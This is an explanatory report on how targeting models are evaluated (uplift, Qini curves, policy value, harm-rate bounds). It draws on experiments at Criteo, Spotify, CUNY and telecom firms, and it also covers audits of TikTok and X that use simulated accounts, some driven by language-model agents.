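Fernández-Loría and Provost used data from an experiment by the advertising platform Criteo. Criteo randomly selected 85 percent of 13,979,592 users to target with an advertisement. The data include 11 features for each user and whether the user converted, which means doing what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something.

Fernández-Loría and Provost set aside a fifth of the users for testing and used the rest to build two decision trees, which sort people into groups by a series of splits on their features. The first, a causal tree, looked for splits that separate users by the size of the advertisement's effect. The second predicted only whether a user would convert without the advertisement. It learned from the untreated users alone, so the causal tree had more than six times as much training data.

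Targeting with the ordinary tree still worked better, producing at least as many conversions as targeting with the causal tree, whatever share of users the advertiser could afford to target. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that this happened because the features that predicted conversions also predicted effects, and conversions were much easier to predict than effects.

A single tree is a fairly crude way to estimate effects, but none of the causal methods that Fernández-Loría and Loría later tried outperformed the conversion model at ranking users or at deciding whom to treat.

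The Spotify experiment in *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* also tested training models directly to choose a treatment. Spotify had four systems for generating playlists and wanted to give each listener the one that would lead them to stream the most songs. It assigned the systems at random, using its existing system 86.68 percent of the time and each of three new ones 4.44 percent of the time. The data contain 770 million observations. The researchers trained decision trees for three objectives, using five features, including country and subscription type.

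| What the tree learned to predict | Error in predicting streams | Error in predicting effects | Increase in streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams under each system | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Effect of each new system | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Best system for each listener | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

Each tree was best at the task it was trained for. The tree with the largest error in predicting effects made the best choices, and its gain in streams was at least 28 percent larger than either alternative's. The three trees' errors in predicting effects look almost the same because the researchers had to compare the predictions with a very noisy substitute for the true effects, which adds about the same large amount to every error.

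The advantage of training for the choice depended on how sensitive the models were to noise. With only one or two features, the trees trained on effects did just as well. With random forests, which reduce this sensitivity by averaging many trees, the advantage over predicting streams was no longer statistically significant.

Giving every listener the system that was best on average did not significantly increase streaming. The entire 3.71 percent gain came from matching systems to listeners, so the effects differed between people by enough to matter commercially, even though the average effect was near zero.

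### Reminders about student aid

Students in the United States have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 community college students at the City University of New York. Randomly chosen students received texts and emails urging them to renew and telling them where to get help. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

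Athey and colleagues asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only some of them. They used the 2017 data, in which half of the 25,167 students were in the control group. An obvious rule is to remind the students who are least likely to file on their own, since they have the most room to improve. A college could apply this rule using only past filing records, without running an experiment.

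| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | less than a third |
| Chosen at random | half |
| Largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simple model based on the chance of filing | about 75% |

The obvious rule, which put the students least likely to file first, did considerably worse than choosing at random. Starting with the students most likely to file worked well, and for large groups it did better than the causal forest, which averages thousands of causal trees.

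The best rule combined the two kinds of prediction. Athey and colleagues first used machine learning to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder. They then assumed that the reminder gave every student an equal push, as in the swimming-pool model, and estimated the size of the push from the experiment. This rule reminds students with intermediate chances first and the least likely filers last. They think a weak nudge works best on students who are already close to filing.

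### Offers to customers who might leave

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two randomised experiments to test the practice of sending retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to a renewal message. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered customers extra credit by text if they topped up.

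Ascarza predicted each customer's risk of leaving and how much the offer would change it. She used simulations on both datasets to compare targeting the highest-risk customers with targeting the most responsive ones (Grewal 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). Targeting the most responsive customers reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting those at highest risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. In some cases, targeting the highest-risk customers increased the number who left.

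A well-meant message can also have this effect across a whole campaign. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an experiment by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher with 65,000 mobile phone users in South America. Their provider recommended cheaper plans to some of them. Over the next three months, 10 percent of those customers left, compared with 6 percent of the control group.

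*Segment Discovery* (2024) reports a similar problem at a company that messaged customers whose retention score, a prediction of whether they would stay, was below 0.391. In a randomised experiment, the messages made almost no difference to customers with scores above 0.6 and tended to make those with low scores more likely to leave. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) uses the same cutoff and seems to analyse the same experiment, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. It reports that a rule based on estimated effects targeted only 6.47 percent of customers and retained more of them than the original rule. It also suggests that the low scorers may have found the messages intrusive.

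Fernández-Loría and Provost also cite an apparent success, in which a telecommunications company used a model that predicted who would leave to choose customers for a campaign. In a randomised test, the campaign raised the rate at which those customers topped up by more than 50 percent. This shows that the campaign worked on the customers the model chose, but not whether other customers would have responded more.

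Ranking customers by an offer's effect on retention may also be a mistake, since some customers are worth more than others and offers cost money. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) instead trained a model on the profit from each offer. They report that in two field experiments, this made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

### Five trials outside marketing

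*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compares targeting by risk with targeting by effect in five randomised trials. People at high risk here are those predicted to have a bad outcome without treatment, such as low income or severe pain.

| Trial | People in the analysis | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting the Ultra Poor, India | 796 | Large one-time grant | Household spending |
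| National Supported Work, US | 722 | Job training | Income in 1978 |
| Sore throat after surgery | 236 | Licorice gargle | Pain after four hours |
| Chronic headache | 401 | Acupuncture | Severity after a year |
| Project STAR, Tennessee | 3,712 | Smaller kindergarten classes | Test scores |

With the features that the trials recorded, targeting by effect did significantly better than targeting by risk only in Project STAR, by far the largest trial. In the other four, the confidence intervals overlapped. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference wasn't significant in any trial. Most of these trials had only a few hundred people, too few to distinguish between the strategies, so they don't show that the strategies work equally well.

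Sharma and Wilder then simulated accurate prediction of effects by giving the model part of each person's outcome in advance, which no real targeting system could have. With this information, targeting by effect clearly performed best in all five trials.

They also deliberately biased the estimates by removing up to 40 percent of the treated people, starting with those who seemed to benefit most, and a matching share of the untreated people, starting with those who seemed to benefit least. Targeting by the biased estimates still produced at least as much total benefit as targeting by risk. It was usually better than targeting by risk even for a policymaker who cared twice as much about someone at the 75th percentile of risk as about someone at the 25th.

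The simulation probably overstates the advantage, because it uses the same outcomes to rank people and to measure their gains. Suppose a pupil in a small class scores 10 points higher than expected because she guessed well. If half the pupils were in small classes, Sharma and Wilder's method would add 20 points to her estimated effect. Her luck would raise her rank and then count as a benefit of choosing her. Even if small classes helped every pupil equally, the method would seem to have found pupils who benefited more than others.

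The results therefore support the claim that accurate effect estimates would be worth having even if they were somewhat biased, but they don't show that a company or government could get such estimates from the data it usually has.

### Why the results differ

Rules based on predicted outcomes chose different kinds of people. Criteo's advertisements went first to the users most likely to convert, whereas the rules that failed chose the students least likely to file and the customers least likely to stay. The student trial also tested the opposite rule on the same students, and choosing those most likely to file worked well.

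Whether it is better to target people at higher or lower risk may depend on how strong the intervention is. A large grant may help the poorest households most, while a text message may do little for a student who has already decided to leave college. In most of Sharma and Wilder's trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more from treatment, although the estimates were very uncertain.

The relationship between risk and treatment effect can also vary between groups. Liu and colleagues give an example from Cook County, Illinois, where a risk score informed recommendations for supervised release before trial. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates slightly more for higher-risk defendants. But among defendants with similar risk scores, the estimated effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants. A single risk cutoff may therefore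 identify the more responsive people within each group but not across groups.

Noise also affects which method works better. In a simulation based on the student data, Athey and colleagues varied how much effects differed between students. The simple model based on the chance of filing outperformed the causal forest when the differences were as large as they had estimated, or half as large. The causal forest did better when they tripled the differences. Halving the number of students worsened the forest's performance relative to the simple model when effects varied little.

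The recorded features sometimes limit how well a model can predict a campaign's effect on each customer. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analysed randomised marketing campaigns covering nearly half a million customers. About two-thirds of the variation in effects came from differences between customers that the recorded features did not capture. Recording the same features for more customers would not help a model find those differences. Customers also became less responsive after repeated messages and recovered only slowly, so an effect measured in one campaign may not apply to the next.

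Finally, a bad targeting rule does more damage when the intervention can backfire. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that reminders discouraged any students from filing, so a bad rule only wasted reminders. In the retention experiments, a bad rule drove customers away. A model trained only on untreated people has no information about whom the intervention harms, and Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that outcome models have done poorly in such cases. These cases matter most to an auditor, and a platform that measures only its average gain could easily miss them.

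### What the type of model tells an auditor

A platform that uses a causal model may still misjudge its effects on the outcome it optimises. Athey and colleagues tested their causal forest by comparing its predicted effects with the differences between treated and untreated students. If the predictions had the right scale, the slope relating actual effects to predicted ones would be 1. The estimated slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, depending on the year and the data used. At a slope of 0.55, if the predicted effects for two groups of students differ by 10 points, the actual effects would differ by about 5.5. The slopes are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.22 to 0.29, so none rules out a true slope of 1. But all are below 1, and Athey and colleagues conclude that the sizes of the estimated effects can't be taken at face value.

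Causal methods can also give different estimates of how much effects vary across the same users. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) applied four such methods to Criteo's data. Their average predicted effects were almost identical, between 0.70 and 0.74 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the predictions across users ranged from 2.2 points with one method to 3.8 with another.

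The top fifth of users, as ranked by the best method, accounted for 78 percent of the total gain. But the researchers also computed confidence intervals for individual users with the causal forest, and classed 98 percent of its estimates as uncertain. An advertiser could make good use of such a ranking even though the data provided little information about any particular user.

Good results don't show that a model has learned effects either. Criteo's most successful tree was trained without data on anyone in the advertised group, and Spotify's best model had the largest error in predicting effects. An auditor who knew only how many conversions or streams these models produced would naturally guess that they had estimated effects well.

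A more useful test is to compare the model's predictions with randomised data that it did not learn from. Athey and colleagues sorted students into four groups by predicted effect and measured the actual effect in each. The groups with higher predictions generally had larger effects, but in one of the four versions of the test the order was partly wrong. A platform with experimental data can run the same test on its own model, and on a harm outcome if it recorded one.

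## What targeting records can and cannot show about harm

An auditor who asks a company how well its system targets users may get any of three kinds of record. Prediction accuracy compares a model's scores with what users later did, and does not measure effects. Ranking measures use a randomised experiment to check whether users with high scores respond more than users with low ones. Policy value uses the same kind of experiment to estimate the average outcome under a targeting rule. The last two can include effect sizes, but only for the outcome the company measured and against the alternative it tested.

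### Prediction accuracy

Companies often summarise a click model's accuracy with its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen user who tapped has a higher score than a randomly chosen user who didn't:

AUC = P(s(Xᵢ) > s(Xⱼ) | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Here s(X) is the score, Y is 1 for users who tapped, and ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

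Suppose the midnight app's model gives every late scroller the same high score and every early sleeper the same low one. If the app notifies everyone, the AUC for predicting who opens the app is 0.71. If it notifies no one, so that notifications cannot influence behaviour, the AUC rises to 0.86, because late scrollers often open the app anyway and early sleepers almost never do.

### Ranking measures

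A company can test a ranking by running a randomised experiment and estimating the average effect among the top tenth of users by score, then the top fifth, and so on.

Since nobody can observe the individual effects that go into such an average, Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe a substitute that an analyst can calculate for each user:

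Γ = T·Y/p − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − p)

T is 1 if the experiment gave the user the intervention and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability of getting it. Suppose Maya would sleep 410 minutes if the app notified her and 440 if it didn't, and a fair coin decides whether it does. Her Γ is 820 if she is notified and −880 if she isn't. Neither value is close to the notification's true effect on her sleep, which is −30 minutes, but their average is exactly −30. Averaging Γ over thousands of users in the top tenth therefore gives a good estimate of the average effect in that tenth.

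Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, compare the effect among the top share u of users with the effect on everyone:

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | score in top u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. A rank-weighted average effect combines its values at every u into one number, using a weight α(u):

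θ = ∫₀¹ α(u) · TOC(u) du

With α(u) = 1, the result depends heavily on the first few users in the ranking. Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, which weights the top and bottom of the ranking equally.

The Qini coefficient also has a graphical meaning. The Qini curve, which some companies call an uplift curve, plots the total gain from treating the top share u, per user in the whole population:

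G(u) = u × (average effect among the top u)

The coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line that random targeting would produce. As *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) explains, the right-hand end of the curve is the average effect of treating everyone, and the curve rises where treatment improves the outcome, stays flat where it makes no difference, and falls where it makes the outcome worse.

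An auditor should ask for the whole curve, because its height is in the units of the outcome, such as minutes. Some companies instead report a normalised coefficient, which has no units because it divides the curve's area by the area for a perfect ranking. Software packages also use different baselines and treat ties differently (Li, 2026, *UpliftBench*), so two coefficients may not be comparable.

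A good ranking doesn't mean the model's effect estimates are accurate. Li tested models on a standard dataset that combines real information about infants in a health programme with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. Across 100 versions of the simulation, the average correlation between models' ranks on Qini and their ranks on accuracy was only 0.07. One model came first on Qini but last on accuracy. Its errors were sometimes in the tens of thousands, although the average outcome was between 2 and 41. The area under the uplift curve, calculated from differences in averages, tracked accuracy much better. Li did not detect the problem with Qini in two other families of datasets and could not explain why it arose in this one.

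Accurate effect estimates don't guarantee a good ranking of users either. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 models on more than 100 partly simulated datasets. The model that estimated individual effects most accurately placed, on average, only 13th by the effect among the fifth of users it ranked highest, and about 12th by Qini.

Ranking measures such as Qini also don't test whether the decision threshold is in the right place. Li used data from a job-training study to choose models for a rule that treats everyone with a predicted effect of zero or more. Choosing by Qini was no better than choosing a model at random, because a model can rank people well and still be wrong about whose effect is above zero. Resetting the threshold removed 81 percent of the loss.

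### Policy value

Policy value takes the threshold into account because it evaluates the rule's actual choices. Athey and colleagues estimate it from randomised data with this formula:

V(π) = E[π(X)·T·Y/p + (1 − π(X))·(1 − T)·Y/(1 − p)]

π(X) is 1 if the rule would treat a user with features X and 0 if it wouldn't. This is the same matching estimate that a company can use to train a rule directly, without the deduction for the cost of treatment.

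Sharma and Wilder split policy value into two parts:

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + P(π(X) = 1) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | π(X) = 1]

The policy value, which is the average outcome under the targeting rule, is the sum of two parts. The first is the untreated average, meaning the average outcome if nobody gets the intervention. The second is the share of users the rule selects, multiplied by the average effect on them. An auditor who knows the policy value, the untreated average and the share selected can therefore work out the average effect per recipient.

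Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding the half of students with the largest predicted effects would raise the share filing for aid on time from 36.5 to 41.2 percent. That is a gain of 4.7 points across all students, or 9.4 points among the students reminded. This is an effect size, but only for filing by the deadline, compared with the college's usual emails. An auditor can't use it to determine whether the reminders made students anxious, or how they would compare with sending no emails at all.

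### The same choices from different effects

Suppose two apps each have three groups of 10,000 users. Both companies know how many minutes a notification adds to each group's use that night, and they send it to each group where it adds more than 2 minutes.

| Users | Effect on use, first app | Effect on use, second app | Decision in both apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +6 min | +20 min | Send |
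| Group B | +3 min | +10 min | Send |
| Group C | +1 min | +1 min | Don't send |
| Total extra use caused | 90,000 min | 300,000 min | |

The two apps notify the same 20,000 people, so a list of recipients can't distinguish them. A normalised Qini coefficient can't either, because both companies have ranked the groups perfectly and score 1. But their policy values differ, since compared with sending nothing, the first rule adds an average of 3 minutes per user across all 30,000 users and the second adds 10.

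Neither figure measures the effect on sleep. In either app, the extra minutes might replace time users would have spent watching television, leaving their sleep unchanged. Or the notification might raise the share of group A with disturbed sleep from 20 to 24 percent, which is 400 more people. The first app could even do more harm than the second if its 6 minutes come just as people are falling asleep and the second app's 20 minutes come earlier in the evening.

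As with Meta's digest experiment, the company could settle this by recording sleep as well as use. Without sleep data, a more precise estimate of the extra minutes doesn't help.

### Tempting inferences from targeting performance

A system can target people accurately and still have little influence on them. The click model's AUC, for example, is highest when there is no notification at all. Even when the ranking in a randomised experiment is perfect, the effects can be tiny. If the notification in the first app added 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 seconds instead of 6, 3 and 1 minutes, the normalised Qini coefficient would still be 1.

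A model can exploit vulnerable users even if it doesn't estimate how advertisements change anyone's behavior, though a company might argue otherwise. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 users have a gambling problem, and they click on betting advertisements 12 percent of the time, while other users click 2 percent of the time. If a model predicts these rates well and the budget covers 5,000 advertisements, targeting the users most likely to click will show every advertisement to someone with a gambling problem. Choosing users at random would reach only about 250 such people. If the advertisement causes 2 percent of the problem gamblers who see it to overspend, the click model causes 100 people to overspend, compared with 5 under random targeting.

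The model can target people with gambling problems without a record of who has one, because browsing habits that predict clicks may identify the same people. It can also do this without data on the advertisement's effects, just as Criteo's best conversion model was trained only on data from people outside the advertised group. Targeting people with high scores can also keep an intervention away from those it would harm, as it did for the early sleepers. The type of model therefore isn't enough to tell whether a system exploits anyone.

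Harm can also be large when targeting performance is weak. Suppose a notification makes every user lose 10 minutes of sleep. No ranking can find users who lose more than others, so TOC(u) is zero for every u, and so is the Qini coefficient. But if all 30,000 users in the example were notified, they would lose a total of 300,000 minutes of sleep in a single night.

Harm from a medical treatment is a reason for concern whether or not a model can predict who will suffer it. In SPRINT, a large trial, intensive blood pressure treatment reduced cardiovascular events but increased serious adverse events, according to Xu and Yadlowsky. When Yadlowsky and colleagues applied rank-weighted measures to SPRINT and a similar trial, they found no significant evidence that effects varied between patients. Other researchers have found signs that both the benefits and the harms vary, but it is unclear how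 well anyone can predict this variation.

### Adding up predicted effects

If a company has a predicted effect for every user, an auditor might want to add the predictions up to estimate the total effect. The sum is reliable only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that among users with the same predicted effect, the true average effect equals the prediction. Xu and Yadlowsky write the condition like this:

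E[Y(1) − Y(0) | τ̂(X) = d] = d

Calibration requires, for example, that users predicted to lose 10 minutes of sleep actually lose 10 minutes on average. A model can rank users well without being calibrated, because doubling every prediction doubles the predicted total loss but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out that a model that predicts the same effect for everyone can be well calibrated, though it is useless for choosing between people.

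Xu and Yadlowsky show how large the error in predicted advertising effects can be. In a sample of Criteo users, the measured effect of advertising was 1,200 extra conversions per million users. A causal forest's predictions added up to 1,100 per million. A random forest that predicted conversions with and without the advertisement and took the difference gave only 15 per million.

An analyst can check calibration on separate randomised data, as Athey and colleagues did for their causal forest. A test that finds no significant miscalibration doesn't show that calibration is good, because a test on a small sample may miss even a large error. Xu and Yadlowsky recommend choosing the largest acceptable error in advance and testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

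Selecting users by their estimated effects can also exaggerate the total effect. Suppose a notification has no effect on anyone's use, but a model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. In a population of 100,000, about 15,900 users will have an estimated effect above the 2-minute threshold. Their average estimate will be about 3.05 minutes, so the company will count over 48,000 extra minutes of use when the true total is zero.

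When an experiment compares several options, the highest estimate is too high on average because luck helps decide which option comes first. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this problem, known as the winner's curse. If a company chooses the best option, overestimating its effect doesn't make the decision worse, so a company focused on decisions may not notice the error.

A common remedy is to choose the rule with one part of the data and evaluate it with another. This works if the second part supplies measured outcomes, but it may fail if the evaluation relies on another model's predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which an outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, then falls abruptly to zero near the maximum dose. If the peak is 100, at 99 percent of the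 maximum, a straight line fits almost all the data well and leads to choosing the maximum dose. The line predicts an outcome of 99.5 at that dose, but the true outcome is 0. Fitting another line to new data gives the same wrong answer, because the error comes from using a straight line and not from chance.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that uses predictions to match refugees with cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no matching method could do better than random assignment. The standard evaluation still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent, similar to published estimates for real refugees. They found that 53 of 55 relevant papers in the journal *Management Science* evaluated their decisions with a model in this way.

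The critics' results do not show that the real matching programmes fail. After they shared their criticism, one of the original research teams used a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes and established that its matching improved employment. In its basic form, this method applies the policy-value formula to data that were not used to choose the rule. Adding a model's predictions to the formula can make the estimate more precise, and if the assignment probabilities are known, the estimate remains unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

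Models can also predict harm where there is none. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) reports simulations in which a treatment harmed no patients, yet models fitted to small and even medium-sized samples predicted that it would harm some. An auditor who trains a model on sleep data and looks for the users with the worst predicted effects could make the same mistake. To guard against this, the auditor can measure the average effect on those users in data that wasn't used to train the model.

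### What the records do establish

Targeting records can show whom a system selected, how often, and which recorded features it used. An auditor can use delivery logs to find how many 15-year-olds got a notification after midnight, how many notifications they got each week, and whether they got more than adults did. Measuring exposure this way doesn't require an experiment.

Such counts also set an upper limit on the number of people directly harmed. In the three-group example, the notification can't directly harm more than the 20,000 people who receive it, though it may affect others through their messages. If a suitable experiment later finds that each notification reduces sleep in a group by 5 minutes on average, the auditor can multiply that by the number sent to the group to estimate its total lost sleep. This assumes that the group resembles the people in the experiment and that a fifth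 notification in a week does as much harm as the first.

A list of the features a targeting system uses, such as age or the time of a user's last activity, shows what information was available to the model, but not how that information changed its choices. Companies may add a measure of each feature's importance. Athey and colleagues calculated one by counting how often the trees in their causal forest split on each feature, giving more weight to early splits. They caution that this measure shows neither the direction nor the size of a feature's influence on effects, and that it may understate yes-or-no features, since a tree may need to split on them only once. A more direct test is to change a user's recorded age and see whether the decision changes.

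### How many people an intervention harms

Even a perfect experiment on sleep could not fully show how many users the notification harmed. Suppose 10 percent of users sleep badly with the notification and 10 percent sleep badly without it, so the average effect is zero. The notification may have harmed no one, because the same people would have slept badly either way. Or it may have made 10 percent of users sleep badly and helped a different 10 percent sleep better. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, because each user is observed in only one condition.

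The fraction harmed is the share of people who would have been well without the intervention and are badly off with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls it the fraction negatively affected and shows that data can determine it exactly only in special cases. For nearly every kind of user, either the outcome with the intervention or the outcome without it would have to be certain. Otherwise, the data give only a range. If q₁ is the share badly off with the intervention and q₀ the share badly off without it, then

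max(0, q₁ − q₀) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(q₁, 1 − q₀)

The share of people harmed is at least the net increase in the share with bad outcomes. It is at most the share who are badly off with the intervention or the share who would have been well without it, whichever is smaller. If 10 percent are badly off both with and without the intervention, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

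An auditor can use features to narrow the range by calculating both limits within each group of similar users and then averaging them across groups. Each row below describes a different invented population, but in all three, 10 percent of users are badly off in each condition.

| What the auditor knows about users | Badly off without → with the notification | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% → 10% | 0 to 10% |
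| Half are light sleepers | Light sleepers 4% → 12%; others 16% → 8% | 4 to 10% |
| A tenth have chronic insomnia | Insomniacs 91% → 91%; others 1% → 1% | 0 to 1.8% |

In the second row, the notification must have harmed at least 8 percent of light sleepers, who are half the users, so the lower limit for all users is 4 percent. In the third row, most people who slept badly would have done so without the notification. At most 9 percent of insomniacs and 1 percent of the others could have gone from a good night to a bad one, so the upper limit falls to 1.8 percent.

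Liang and Wu (2025) report in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* that dividing users into finer groups never widens the true range of possible harm rates. They prove that at most four well-chosen groups give the narrowest range the features allow. Estimates from hundreds of small groups can mislead, however, because random differences between treated and untreated users start to look like harm. Suppose every group has 100 treated and 100 untreated users, and the true rate of the bad outcome is 10 percent for both. The estimated lower limit on the harm rate will average about 1.7 percent, though the true lower limit is zero. Liang and Wu therefore use separate data to choose the groups.

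Kallus applied the method to an experiment with job-counselling programmes in France, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. Without the participants' features, the data were compatible with no one being worse off. Once Kallus included them, the lower limit on the share of people harmed and its confidence interval were above zero, so the change must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found. Kallus could not tell from the data which people these were.

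*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an average effect for each group doesn't remove the uncertainty, because people within a group can respond in opposite ways. It also gives limits for outcomes with more than two values, such as minutes of sleep. Suppose F₁(t) is the share of people who sleep t minutes or less with the notification, and F₀(t) is the share without it. The share who lose any sleep is then at least the largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t), or zero if that is never positive. For example, if 30 percent sleep six hours or less with the notification and 22 percent without it, at least 8 percent lost sleep. This measure counts a lost minute and a lost night equally, so an auditor also needs the average effect.

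*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) defines the harm rate among users with the same features in order to design targeting rules that keep it low. A company that selects users only by average effect could approve a notification that helps slightly more people in a group than it harms.

The same uncertainty applies to group A in the three-group example, where disturbed sleep rises from 20 to 24 percent, a net increase of 400 people. Without more information about the 10,000 users, we cannot tell whether the notification disturbed the sleep of only 400 people, or of as many as 2,400 while improving the sleep of 2,000 others.

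## Audits of what users are shown, and their use by regulators

In an exposure audit, the auditor records what a platform shows to a set of accounts and compares what each account received. This provides information similar to a company's delivery logs, which people outside the company rarely get to see. The audit does not measure how the content affects anyone.

Some auditors collect data from real users, who download and donate the history that a platform holds on them or install a browser extension that logs their feed. These data capture real behaviour and recommendations. But Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, point out that volunteers come with preferences and past exposure that researchers can't fully observe. If a volunteer's feed is full of dieting videos, the platform may be responding to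 her age, her searches last year or how long she watches each video, and her data alone may not show which.

Other auditors simulate users by opening accounts, often called sock puppets, and controlling what each one watches and likes. These accounts used to follow simple scripts, but auditors can now use a language model to choose how an account responds to each post.

### Simulated accounts on TikTok

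Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated accounts for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They gave each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Most accounts also took one side of the topic.

Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos in full, liking and bookmarking them. After waiting a day, it browsed TikTok's For You feed for up to about an hour a day, usually for 15 days. A language model checked each video's description and transcript for a match with the account's interests. The account watched and liked the matches and skipped everything else after a second or two.

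Half of the 64 one-sided accounts also watched 25 cooking videos at the start, as a neutral interest. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and the polarising topics almost disappeared. The other half started with only polarising videos but watched any cooking videos the feed later offered. Results for this second group differed greatly by topic.

| Topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic | Course over 15 days |
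|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few early on, then mostly cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, but cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Mostly 60 to 80 percent of the feed after the first day |

Because the researchers chose each account's topic, the differences come from how TikTok responded to the accounts' behaviour and from which videos were available, not from the personalities or histories of real users. Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok has a neutralising effect on topics prone to misinformation.

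The accounts' own behaviour probably contributed to this. A climate account that saw almost no climate videos had little to like except cooking videos, so each session gave TikTok more reason to show it cooking. All 64 accounts watched the cooking videos, and someone who skips them might end up with a very different feed.

The remaining four accounts watched political videos from both sides. On a scale from 1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two shares, left-leaning videos rose from 85 to 90 percent of the total. Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for the preference for left-leaning videos, but their test can't give a p-value below about 0.03 when it compares four values with four others. The calculation must have treated many measurements from the same accounts as independent,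 so it gives little idea of what another four accounts would be shown. Earlier studies found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos around the 2024 US election, and Pecher and colleagues accept that their result may reflect the news at the time.

### Agents that differ only in what the platform sees

An auditor who wants to know how a platform treats teenagers might compare an account that poses as a 15-year-old with one that poses as a 45-year-old. Usually the two accounts also behave differently, because the auditor has tried to make each one realistic. Morosini and colleagues write this comparison as

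E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Y summarises what an account was shown, such as the share of toxic posts. S is a signal that the platform can see or infer, such as age, and π is the account's policy, meaning its rule for responding to each post. The difference mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. To isolate the effect of the signal, the auditor has to use the same policy on both sides:

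Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Morosini and colleagues audited X with 1,120 automated accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey-based classification of political views. Each persona served as a GPT-4o prompt for 80 accounts, which the researchers randomly divided into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's original profile, and each of the other three changed one attribute, either the birth date, the display name (to suggest a different gender) or the location of the IP address. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on X's algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The AI agent running the account could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

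This is a true randomised experiment that uses accounts instead of people. Accounts with the same persona follow the same policy but may take different actions. If a later birth date changes the first day's posts, the agent will like different posts, which may change the feed further. The estimate includes this feedback, as it should, because the same thing would happen to a real user.

Averaged across personas, changing the signals made little difference to what X showed. But the effects differed between personas, and about twice as many were statistically significant as chance would produce. Roughly half of the significant effects could therefore be due to chance, and the researchers can't tell which. An auditor who finds that one kind of teenager gets more harmful posts should repeat the test with new accounts before relying on the result.

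Morosini and colleagues argue that the language model's biases cancel out, because the same model controls the accounts on both sides of each comparison. This makes the comparison fair, but the result may still not apply to real people. If the effect of age depends on how an account behaves, as the differences between personas suggest, agents that behave unlike real 15-year-olds may give the wrong answer for 15-year-olds. The prompt told these agents to engage with at least one in every five posts. The time they spent on a post depended on how fast the model ran, which would be a serious problem on a platform that ranks videos by viewing time.

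The experiment also compared the two feeds, using an amplification ratio:

A = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

X's For You feed amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas. The ratio measures the whole difference between the two feeds, including posts that For You adds from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

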